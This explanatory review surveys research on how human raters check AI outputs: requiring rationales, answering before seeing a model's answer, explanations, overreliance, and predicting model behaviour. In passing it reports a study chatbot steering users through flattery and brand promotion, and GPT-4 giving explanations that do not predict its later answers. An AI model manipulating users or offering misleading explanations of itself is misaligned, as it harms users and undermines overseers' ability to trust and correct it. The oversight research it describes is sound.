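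McDonnell and colleagues also used the passages to decide which ratings to count. For each page, they measured how much text each pair of passages had in common, then rounded the highest similarity down to the nearest 10% to get a cut-off, so 87% became 80%. They kept only the ratings whose passage was at least that similar to another passage. This raised the accuracy of five workers from 92% to 96%. The procedure filters individual ratings rather than giving reliable raters more weight. It needs at least three raters, because with two it always keeps both ratings.

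### How the interface changes the reasons

This filter works only if people who reach the right verdict tend to point to the same text, and often they don't. In *Explaining Why* (Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues, 2022), 332 participants labeled ten film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the words that supported each label. They agreed almost unanimously on the labels, but their agreement on which words to highlight was only about 0.3, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A filter based on overlap could have discarded many of these correct labels.

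The researchers tried six sets of instructions. In one, they asked participants to highlight "the most important" words and phrases, in another "ALL" of them, and in two they told participants to aim for 10% to 20% of the review. The amount highlighted changed little, with the median participant highlighting between 9% and 13% of the words under every set.

The interface had a larger effect on how much participants highlighted. The median participant highlighted 14% of the words when they could drag the mouse across a phrase, but only 6% when they had to click each word separately. When a review called a film the "worst movie I have seen", 9 of the 18 people who could drag highlighted the whole phrase, compared with 3 of the 18 who had to click. In a third group, who had to click and were asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases", only one person did. Everyone in all three groups highlighted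 "worst".

Short highlights can lose the context that a second reader needs. Some participants also had to highlight evidence for the label they had rejected. In two of the three groups that did this, more than 70% of people highlighted the same word for both labels at least once, such as "interesting" in "not very interesting".

Sullivan and colleagues found that highlighting evidence for one label took about 2.5 times as long as labelling alone, and highlighting evidence for both took 3.8 times as long. Experienced workers on Mechanical Turk, by contrast, needed only two extra seconds. Those workers had done at least 20 tasks and had to find only one passage per page, while Sullivan's participants labelled ten film reviews and looked for every important word. The time a rationale adds therefore probably depends a good deal on what counts as one and how much practice raters have had.

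### Extra work for one verdict only

The Mechanical Turk workers had to supply a passage whatever rating they gave. Many review forms ask for an explanation only when the reviewer rejects something, which makes accepting it easier. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar rule with 2,784 people. Each participant saw a table and a greenhouse gas figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted from a company report, and marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they chose "incorrect". Typing a correction is different from writing a reason, but it also adds work to only one of the verdicts.

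Participants who had to supply corrections were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the others. They missed more of the wrong figures, and their accuracy was higher only because they also rejected fewer right ones. The requirement thus increased overreliance and reduced underreliance. When the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they had taken, the difference in accuracy disappeared, but those who had to supply corrections still made fewer corrections.

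Beck and colleagues think people were avoiding work, as survey respondents do when they learn that a "yes" brings follow-up questions. That would explain the missed errors. The drop in wrongly rejected figures may instead come from checking, since someone who goes back to the table for the right value may discover that the AI's figure was correct. Either way, the rise in accuracy would have misled a supervisor who cares mainly about catching errors.

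The researchers recommend having one group judge the figures and another correct the ones marked wrong. A supervisor could also ask for evidence with both verdicts, as in the web-page experiment, so that accepting an answer takes as much work as rejecting it.

However, a form can't make up for missing knowledge. Participants caught 82% of errors that looked like a mistyped digit, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. People who had expressed more scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier also caught more errors.

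### Turning explanations into finer scores

Raters who choose the same rating may mean different things by it. One might rate an answer "missing major information" because it leaves out half the story, and another because it leaves out one important fact. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used raters' explanations to recover such differences. Eight crowdworkers judged how completely language models had answered questions about news articles. They chose one of four levels, from "complete" to "missing all", explained their choice and listed the sentences the answer should have covered.

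For ratings between those extremes, the researchers gave GPT-4 the article, the rating, the explanation, the list of sentences and a scoring rubric, and asked it for a score from 0 to 100. For example, the rubric took off 5 to 30 points for missing minor details and at least 40 for a missing major part. Developers can write such a rubric after collecting the ratings, so they can change how much each kind of omission matters without hiring the raters again.

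Three experts applied the same rubric to 145 of the crowdworkers' judgements. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' mean scores by 8.1 points on average. The difference was 10.1 points when the four levels were converted to fixed scores of 100, 70, 30 and 0, and 12.9 points when GPT-4 scored without the rubric.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from spacing the four levels better. When the researchers gave every judgement at a level the average of GPT-4's scores for that level, the difference from the experts was 8.4 points, almost as small as when GPT-4 scored each explanation separately. The individual explanations helped to rank answers that lacked minor details, but didn't reliably help with answers that lacked major information, where the experts also agreed poorly with each other.

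These scores measure how well GPT-4 translated the crowdworkers' opinions into numbers, so a crowdworker who had misread the article would get an accurate score for a mistaken opinion. Agreement between crowdworkers was about the same before the conversion (0.33) and after it (0.32).

### Reasons in preference data

Developers also train chatbots on preference data, in which people compare two outputs and choose the better one. The choice alone doesn't show what the person was looking for. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 general readers to compare passages in which human writers and chatbots imitated famous authors. When the chatbots worked from ordinary prompts, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing for its quality, but the general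 readers preferred the chatbots' writing.

Clichés seem to explain part of the trained readers' dislike. A developer who pooled the two groups' choices would train on contradictory preferences without knowing why they conflicted. If readers gave a reason for each choice, the developer could at least separate those who objected to clichés from those who disagreed about something else.

It is less clear that reasons improve the trained model. Sullivan and colleagues cite work from 2007 to 2020 in which training on highlighted rationales made models worse, helped only slightly, or improved something secondary such as the models' explanations. They also point out that if collecting rationales takes 2.5 times as long, the rationales have to improve the model as much as 2.5 times as many labelled examples would. Those results may not apply to reward models, which score a chatbot's outputs during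 training and can learn from written reasoning.

### Showing raters a model's reasoning

Some researchers have also given raters a model's reasons to read. In *ReasonScaffold*, Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026) had four annotators label 500 remarks from conversations for sentiment and for whether each expressed an opinion. The annotators first worked alone, then read a language model's reasoning about each remark without seeing the model's label. They could revise their own labels if the reasoning pointed out something they had missed.

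The researchers measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa rose from 0.76 to 0.98 for sentiment and from 0.73 to 0.85 for opinions. The annotators had changed only 0.74% of the sentiment labels and 1.05% of the opinion labels.

So few changes can't raise kappa that far on a balanced set of remarks. Any two annotators gave the 500 remarks 1,000 sentiment labels in total, and 0.74% of 1,000 is about seven changes, enough to settle at most seven disagreements. Those changes could explain the rise to near-perfect agreement only if the annotators gave one particular label to well over 90% of the remarks, because a few disagreements change kappa a lot when one label dominates.

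Even a large rise in agreement wouldn't show that the labels had become more accurate. Suppose two raters each get 80% of yes/no questions right and make their mistakes independently. They will both be right on 64% of the questions and both be wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68%. If both then copy a model that is right 75% of the time, they will agree on every question, but their accuracy will fall to 75%.

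In the web-page experiment, agreement and accuracy rose together when workers had to supply passages. But those workers weren't all given the same advice, and the researchers could compare their ratings with official judgements. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava did not measure accuracy, and they accept that the model's reasoning may have given annotators a shared bias. They argue that annotators weren't simply following the model, because they changed few labels and changed them in both directions. But a model can also push people in both directions if it rates some remarks more positively than they did and others more negatively. Hiding the model's label may not protect annotators much, because reasoning that describes a remark as an indirect complaint more or less implies that they should mark it negative.

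### When a chatbot writes the rater's reasons

McDonnell and colleagues expected rationales to discourage cheating because inventing a plausible reason for a random answer would take as much effort as doing the task honestly. That was reasonable in 2016, but a rater can now paste the task into a chatbot and get a verdict and a fluent reason for it in seconds. If the rater uses the model being checked, the developer is paying for that model's evaluation of its own output instead of a human's.

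Filtering by overlap could make this worse. Raters who use the same chatbot will probably submit similar passages, so the filter would tend to keep their ratings and discard the rating from the person who read the page herself.

Supervisors can screen rationales with software that detects AI-written text. In a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, one such detector, Pangram, flagged 97% of the passages that chatbots wrote from ordinary prompts and none of those by human writers. But when the researchers further trained a chatbot on a single author's books, Pangram flagged only 3% of its passages.

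Few raters would go to that much trouble for five cents, so a detector might catch many of the lazy ones. But the passages in the study were up to 450 words long, while a rationale may be only a sentence or two, which gives a detector much less text to analyze. A detector also can't catch someone who gets the verdict from a chatbot and writes the reason in her own words. It wouldn't help in a task like the web-page one either, because a chatbot could choose which sentences to copy, but a person would have written them. A supervisor might do better to include some questions that popular chatbots are known to get wrong, and look for raters who repeatedly make those mistakes.

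## Answering before seeing the model's answer

A model's answer may shape what a rater thinks before she writes her justification. Having her answer the question first is meant to prevent this.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to the first answer they see. Suppose the model has wrongly said that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. An evaluator who reads this first will probably start by assuming it is right and look for obvious errors. If she finds none, she will accept it. If she answers the question before seeing the model's answer, she has to think about what each drug does.

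Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite evidence from Green and Chen (2019) that people decided better when they saw an algorithm's recommendation after making up their own minds. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because assessing every recommendation is tiring, so people instead form a general opinion of how good the AI is and use that to decide whether to follow it. Explanations don't necessarily help, because people may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent.

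Doctors face a similar problem with their first impressions. Medical researchers have tried to interrupt quick diagnoses with checklists, time-outs and a requirement to rule out an alternative. The term "cognitive forcing" comes from that work.

### What each step records

If the supervisor already knows the right answers to some of the questions, he can use the evaluator's first answers to measure her unaided accuracy and compare it with the model's.

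After the evaluator answers a question, the interface reveals the model's answer, and the two can be compared. Suppose the model is right on 80% of yes/no questions and the evaluator's mistakes are independent of the model's. How much a match should change the supervisor's confidence in the model's answer depends on how accurate the evaluator is.

| Evaluator's unaided accuracy | First answer matches the model's | Model right when they match | Model right when they differ |
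|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% of questions | 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 62% | 90% | 63% |
| 90% | 74% | 97% | 31% |

If a supervisor rechecks only the 38 questions in every 100 on which the model and the 70% accurate evaluator disagree, she will find 14 of the model's 20 errors. If the evaluator had seen the model's answers first and copied them, there would be no disagreements to recheck. In practice, people and models often fail on the same hard questions, so a match is weaker evidence that the model is right than the table suggests.

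Her revisions show how she uses the model. In those 38 disagreements, the model is right 24 times and she is right 14 times. She will score 80% if she always switches to the model's answer and 70% if she never does. To beat the model, she has to keep more right answers than wrong ones when they disagree.

All of this assumes that the evaluator puts effort into her first answer. If she knows she can change it without penalty, she may click anything and wait to see the model's answer, so a supervisor should score the first answer as well as the final one.

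### The carbohydrate experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing on 199 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, picking both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar the flavour would be. In a quarter of the meals, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing an ingredient that contained few.

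With the ordinary displays, workers saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. One version also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The researchers compared these displays with three forcing designs. In "on demand", workers had to click a button to see the suggestion. In "update", they answered first and could then revise. In "wait", they spent 30 seconds looking at a message that the AI was processing the image.

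| | No AI | Ordinary displays | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing reduced workers' overreliance on the AI when they chose which ingredient to remove, but overall accuracy didn't improve. The averages imply that workers also rejected more good advice, with the share who removed the right ingredient on meals where the AI was right falling from about 72% to 67%. Both groups stayed far below the 75% they could have reached on that choice by always following the AI.

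These results don't isolate the effect of answering first, because the 27% and 48% pool all three forcing designs. The designs didn't differ significantly, so workers may have gained as much from waiting 30 seconds as from committing to an answer. Workers with no AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong. If workers in the "update" group did about as well before seeing the AI's answer and finished near the pooled 27%, many must have abandoned a right answer when they saw the AI's wrong one.

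Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that people dislike the designs that protect them best. Workers rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Their ratings of trust and willingness to use the system were slightly lower, but not significantly. The conclusion rests mainly on the finding that workers who trusted and liked a system more did worse when the AI was wrong. That correlation could simply mean that trusting people check less.

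The researchers also divided the workers by need for cognition, a trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among those high in it, forcing cut the rate of following the AI's wrong choice from 77% to 57%. Among those low in it, the fall from 50% to 37% was not significant. But both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group, which weakens the evidence that forcing mainly helps people who like thinking. Only the high group trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less.

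### Later tests of forcing

Results on forcing have been mixed since then. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among people low in need for cognition. In another experiment the paper describes, people saw part of the AI's solution and had to work out the rest. They relied less on wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better still. If the benefit came only from making people think, hiding part of the solution should have worked better than showing all of it.

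In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' own experiment, 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or promoting a brand. Without any protection, participants followed 71.7% of the recommendations it steered them toward. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When participants also had to type a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which wasn't significantly different from either of the other results. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but there was no sign that typing a response helped.

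Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied a case where answering first would be impractical. Their 214 participants used an AI system for writing tasks, such as one based on a long set of product reviews. The system produced a draft and a plan of the steps it would take. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some about what would happen if a key step changed, and some about both, while a control group answered none.

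The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Asking both kinds of question seemed to bring no further benefit and may have been harmful. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so their opinions would have been a poor guide to choosing a design. The questions about assumptions probably worked better because a bad plan often rests on a bad assumption, while imagining a changed step can distract someone from the plan she has to judge.

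These experiments differ too much to tally successes and failures, but they suggest that a pause or a compulsory text box is unlikely to help unless it directs people towards something that would expose the error. People may also learn to click through interruptions if there are too many. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles that language models play in human decisions, cites findings that forcing can make people defer more to machines, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians.

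### Revealing the answer and the explanation separately

Most experiments show the model's answer and its explanation together, which makes it hard to tell which one changed people's minds. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed them separately in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing and eight panels to choose from. The students answered and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could revise both after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either text written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map of the parts of the image that most affected a specialised puzzle-solving model's output.

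| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The students' accuracy rose when they saw the answer, and their confidence rose when they saw the explanation. Without the middle stage, the researchers would have seen both rise together and might have credited the explanations with the gain in accuracy.

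The first answers also made it possible to study disagreements. Students' first answers differed from the AI's in 206 cases, and the published percentages imply that the AI was right in 108 of them, or 52%. The students had heard that the AI was right about 76% of the time. That figure combined two models' results on different sets of puzzles, so the comparison is rough, but students had more reason to doubt the AI when they disagreed with it than the 76% figure suggested.

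When the AI's answer differed from a student's first answer, the student ended up with the right answer 65% of the time if the AI was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. With explanations, the first figure was 62%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the second was still 34%. There was no sign that explanations helped students spot the AI's mistakes, although a sample of 27 might not be large enough to detect a small benefit.

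A second experiment by the same team had a very different result. They gave 80 students ten logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with answers from ChatGPT-5 that were right on six of the ten. Students who saw only the model's answer scored 48.5%. Those who also saw an explanation written by the model scored 72.5%, well above the 60% they would have got by always accepting its answer. Those who saw an expert's explanation instead scored only 55.5%, and those who saw the model's stated probabilities scored 47.0%.

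About two-thirds of the 24-point gain came from students accepting the model's right answers more often (89.2% of the time, up from 62.5%). The rest came from catching its errors. Students who saw the model's explanation found the right answer on 47.5% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answer.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems, but that readers have to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. The experiments also used different models, and the LSAT students didn't answer first, so the cause of the difference in results is uncertain. The LSAT result shows that people who see an answer and its explanation together don't necessarily do worse than the model alone.

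### When checking is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) helps explain some of these differences by treating overreliance as a choice. Someone with an AI's answer can accept it, check it or solve the problem herself, and she weighs the effort each option takes against what she gains by being right.

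Suppose, for illustration, that a right answer is worth ten minutes of an evaluator's time and the model is right 80% of the time. A perfect check would correct the other 20% of answers, so it is worth at most two minutes. If the model is right 95% of the time, the check is worth at most 30 seconds. A sensible, diligent evaluator will therefore check less as models improve, unless checking gets quicker or mistakes do more harm.

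Five experiments tested this account with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path to that exit drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

Drawing the path reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes, on a 50-by-50 grid, where following a line is much easier than searching for a route. It didn't help in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, or in medium-sized ones, where the researchers had expected it to. When written directions such as "left, up, right" replaced the line, people accepted about as many wrong answers as people given no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

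Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when correct answers paid more. In the final experiment, they valued explanations more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow, as the account predicts.

Evaluators who answer first have to solve the whole problem themselves, after which comparing their answer with the model's takes almost no effort. That is reasonable for a small maze but wasteful for a large one, where they could trace the model's path to the exit in seconds instead of searching for their own. The result with partial solutions also fits this explanation, since a complete solution is usually easier to check than half of one.

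But the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A language model can support a wrong medical answer with an argument in which each sentence looks plausible. Reading that argument takes little effort, but it is a weak check on the answer.

### Leaving out the verdict

Asking people to answer first delays the model's recommendation but doesn't change the explanation that comes with it. Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that withholding a recommendation makes people consider their options, but the explanation they then see covers only the machine's choice and doesn't help them judge the alternatives. A designer could instead show the evidence and leave out the recommendation.

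In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tried this at Google DeepMind. They hired people to judge whether sentences from Google's Gemini models were accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. On 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and the average human rater 75.1%.

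The fact-checker lost its advantage over the human raters on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. It was right on 60.5% of them, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. Using the raters' majority vote on these 280 sentences and the fact-checker's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of assistance against no assistance, with an average of 72 raters in each condition. On the 280 difficult sentences, when the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, raters who saw search results and selected quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the hidden verdict was wrong, assisted raters were right 64.0% of the time and unaided raters 61.5%, a difference that wasn't significant. This was the only kind of assistance that improved accuracy when the verdict was right without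 reducing it when the verdict was wrong.

Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict scored between 84% and 86% when the fact-checker was right, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Wrong verdicts shown with a confidence score also lowered raters' scores. Wrong verdicts shown alone had no significant effect, so the harm came mainly from verdicts accompanied by reasoning or a confidence score. Raters who saw only search results, or two opposing arguments, did about as well as unaided raters, perhaps because they ignored the material.

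When the researchers combined the fact-checker's confident verdicts with the votes of raters who had seen the quotations, accuracy rose to 91.3%. In a later round, the raters had more practice and scored 82.7% unaided on the full set. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing raters everything, including the verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate than giving them no help.

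A smaller change in presentation may also matter. MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* reports an experiment in which a biased AI system strongly influenced people when its output was an instruction, such as to call the police. When it only flagged a risk of violence, people kept to their original, unbiased decisions.

A rater who sees quotations without a verdict has to reach her own conclusion, as does one who answers before seeing the verdict, but she doesn't have to rely on memory. Jain and colleagues did not test having raters commit to an answer and then see the verdict, so we don't know which approach works better. A supervisor could combine them by showing the quotations and recording the rater's answer before revealing the verdict.

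### When the evaluator doesn't know the answer

A layperson who has to answer a question about surgery may just guess. Critics of answering first can argue that she will then anchor on her own worthless guess instead of the model's answer, which is usually right.

People seem to drop answers they know are guesses. In the puzzle experiment, students who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 82% of the time when their confidence was 1 out of 5, but only 36% of the time when it was 5. Wrong answers that people feel sure of are more of a problem. The students' average confidence was 3.66 although only 37% of their first answers were right, so some must have felt fairly sure of wrong answers.

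On yes/no questions, the objection holds for anyone who is no better than chance. A supervisor learns nothing from whether that person agrees with the model, as the first row of the earlier table shows. The freelancers who judged two-option questions about Lojban recorded a probability before they saw GPT-4's answer, which showed how much the answer changed their estimate. But the first probability from someone who didn't know Lojban could hardly help to show whether GPT-4 was right.

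With more options, a weak evaluator can still be useful. Suppose she solves 37% of eight-option puzzles, the model solves 76%, and their errors are independent and evenly spread over the wrong options. When they agree, the model will be right 93% of the time, because they will rarely pick the same wrong option. Her agreement makes the model's answer more likely to be right as long as she does better than chance, which is 12.5% here.

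An evaluator who is less accurate than the model overall can also be more accurate on the questions the model tends to get wrong. Jain and colleagues' raters were less accurate than the fact-checking model across the full set, but they did better on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was lowest. A supervisor should measure people's first answers on the questions where the model tends to fail before deciding that those answers are worthless.

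For some tasks, answering first is a bad idea even if the evaluator is competent. Solving a hard sudoku can take an hour, while checking a completed one takes a few minutes, and a failed attempt doesn't show whether the model's grid is right. Writing a report before reading the model's version would use up the time the model was supposed to save. Questions about the report's assumptions, like those Ghosh and colleagues used, are a more practical way to make a reviewer think.

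If evaluators know only some of the answers, the form could offer "I don't know" as a first answer. Evaluators would then not have to guess, and the supervisor could see which final verdicts depend entirely on the model.

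## Predicting what a model will answer: how people do

Predicting a model's answer tests what an evaluator knows about the model, including anything she has learned from an explanation, whereas having her first answer the question herself tests her knowledge of medicine or law.

### How the tests work

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed forward and counterfactual simulation. In their version of the counterfactual task, people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and say what would have to change in the input to produce a different output. Later researchers have mostly changed the input themselves and asked people to predict the new output, which is how *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the task.

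Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, worked out a careful procedure for each task. Their forward test had four steps:

1. People studied 16 inputs with the model's outputs.
2. They predicted the model's outputs for new inputs.
3. They studied the original 16 again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs a second time.

In the counterfactual test, people saw an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and later with one.

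In both tests, people see explanations for different inputs from the ones whose answers they have to predict. Otherwise an explanation could give the answer away, as when a chatbot's explanation ends with "so the answer is no". Counterfactual simulation avoids this problem, so it suits language models' explanations of their own answers.

To score the predictions, let pᵢ be a person's prediction for input xᵢ and g(xᵢ) the model's actual output. Over N predictions, accuracy is

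A = (1/N) Σ 1[pᵢ = g(xᵢ)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The simulatability gain is

G = A(with explanation) − A(without explanation)

If people correctly predict 70% of a model's outputs without explanations and 75% with them, the gain is 5 percentage points. The gain is negative if people predict less accurately with explanations. People who already predict well have little room to improve, so some researchers who use language models as predictors normalise the gain.

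Studies need a condition without explanations because people can often predict a model's answers without help. They can assume that it knows what most people know and that it will answer similar questions alike. If people predict 80% of outputs correctly after reading explanations, the explanations may have raised their score from 60% or lowered it from 85%.

Hase and Bansal compare the same people before and after they see explanations and credit any improvement to the explanations, but some of it could come from practice. By the second round, people have studied the examples twice and already seen the test inputs once. A second group that did both rounds without explanations would show how much of the improvement comes from practice.

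People also have to know that their task is to predict the model's answers rather than the correct ones. If a model gets 80% of yes/no questions right, a pharmacist who knows all the correct answers but nothing about the model will predict it 80% of the time just by answering correctly. Telling her to predict the model helps only if she has some idea where it goes wrong.

Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them. Anyone who always gave the true answer would score 50%, the same as a coin toss. In the counterfactual test, they also made sure the model's output changed for half of the altered inputs, so repeating the original output would score 50% too. But this means the model is wrong far more often in these tests than in ordinary use, so people's scores don't show how well they would predict its answers there.

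### Pork belly in Casablanca

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of what a predictor can infer with and without an explanation. GPT-4 answered yes to "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" A BLT is a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich. The altered question was "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?"

Without an explanation, the predictor has to guess why GPT-4 answered "yes" to the first question. The reason may have been the bacon, since most Moroccans are Muslims and don't eat pork. GPT-4 should then answer yes for pork belly too. But the reason may have been that few cafés in Morocco serve American sandwiches, which implies nothing about pork belly. GPT-4 might also tend to answer yes to any question that begins "Is it hard". A sensible predictor would lean towards yes without being sure.

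GPT-4 explained that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. This rules out the idea about American sandwiches. If pork is the obstacle, pork belly should be hard to find too, so the predictor can now be almost certain that GPT-4 will say yes.

GPT-4 said no. Its explanation was factually correct and made sense, but it would have misled anyone who used it to predict GPT-4's answer. As a hypothetical example, suppose 60 out of 100 people predict "yes" without the explanation and 95 do with it. Accuracy drops 35 points, from 40% to 5%, while the predictors become more confident.

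The explanation may still have accurately described how GPT-4 reached its first answer. GPT-4 might have relied on the scarcity of pork when asked about the sandwich, and on something else, such as hotels that cater to tourists, when asked about the pork belly. But an overseer needs to know what the model will do next, and an explanation that doesn't apply to such a similar question is of little use for that.

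### Early experiments

The first careful measurements are now mainly of historical interest because the models were much simpler than today's. Hase and Bansal used small neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained 32 undergraduates to use five kinds of explanation and collected 2,166 predictions. Without explanations, the students correctly predicted 69.7% of outputs in the forward test and 63.1% in the counterfactual test.

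| Method | What the explanation showed | Forward gain (points) | Counterfactual gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | How much each important word or attribute counted | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | A rule that makes the same output very likely | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | The most similar known case | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | A series of edits that flips the output | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | The other four combined | −2.1 | +7.4 |

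Only the 9.5-point gain was statistically significant, and the margins of error were about 8 to 12 points either way. When the researchers grouped the results by type of data instead, the only significant gain was 11.3 points, for LIME on the personal records. Across these 20 comparisons, about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation had any effect, and Hase and Bansal found two. The experiment is therefore more useful for its procedure than as evidence for any of the five methods.

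The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the system had produced its output. There was no sign that students predicted better from explanations they rated highly, although the estimates were too rough to rule out a modest link.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer yes/no questions and explain their answers in ordinary prose. Language models then wrote altered questions that each explanation seemed to bear on, and crowdworkers judged what answer the explanation implied. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies a "yes" to "Can pigs use chopsticks?", since pigs are omnivores. The researchers would drop that question if the explanation were "Omnivores can eat meat", which doesn't imply an answer to it. An explanation's *precision* is the share of remaining questions on which the model gave the implied answer.

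Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. It did not clearly differ between reasoning the model wrote out before answering and justifications it gave afterwards, although the researchers had expected the reasoning to be more precise.

Nobody predicted the answers without an explanation, so these percentages don't show how much the explanations helped. To check that the explanations affected the predictions, Chen and colleagues made a model argue for an answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. This shows that a bad explanation can mislead people, but not that an ordinary one helps, since people might have done just as well with no explanation.

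The researchers also tested whether more plausible explanations are better at helping people predict a model's answers. People rated four explanations per question, two from each model, for factual accuracy and logic. The correlation between plausibility and precision was only about 0.02, although the raters' scores correlated with each other at about 0.38. Chen and colleagues warn that training a model on people's approval of its explanations may therefore not make the explanations more predictive.

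GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, so the precision figures are weak evidence about current models. The warning about approval may still apply, because it concerns how people judge explanations, and the students' ratings of very different explanations in 2020 were no better a guide.

### Do self-explanations help people predict?

Hong and Roth (2026) added the missing condition in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Like Chen and colleagues, they used StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require some unstated reasoning, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" They took 50 questions that GPT-4 had answered and explained, and altered each in seven ways.

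The participants were 28 volunteer university students, most of whom used language models often. They saw the original question, the "robot's" answer and an altered question. For each altered question, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5, predicted the robot's answer and wrote a short justification. They were told to predict the robot's answer even if they thought it was wrong. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. They always had to choose yes or no, so people who had no idea gave the lowest confidence rating and guessed.

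Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate the model, but the accuracy gain is weak evidence for this. They evaluated 100 questions of each type, so the gain is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. They report no significance test, and chance or practice could account for a difference that small.

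People's confidence in their predictions rose much more than their accuracy, which hardly improved. The students who solved visual puzzles in Cohen and colleagues' experiment also became more confident after reading explanations without becoming more accurate.

Accuracy depended much more on how the researchers altered the question than on whether people saw an explanation.

| Alteration | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
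|---|---|---|
| Changed a word of degree, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Added relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced the key term with a similar or broader one | 76% | 80% |
| New question by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| New question by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| New question by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Reversed an assumption ("If … were not so") | 36% | 40% |

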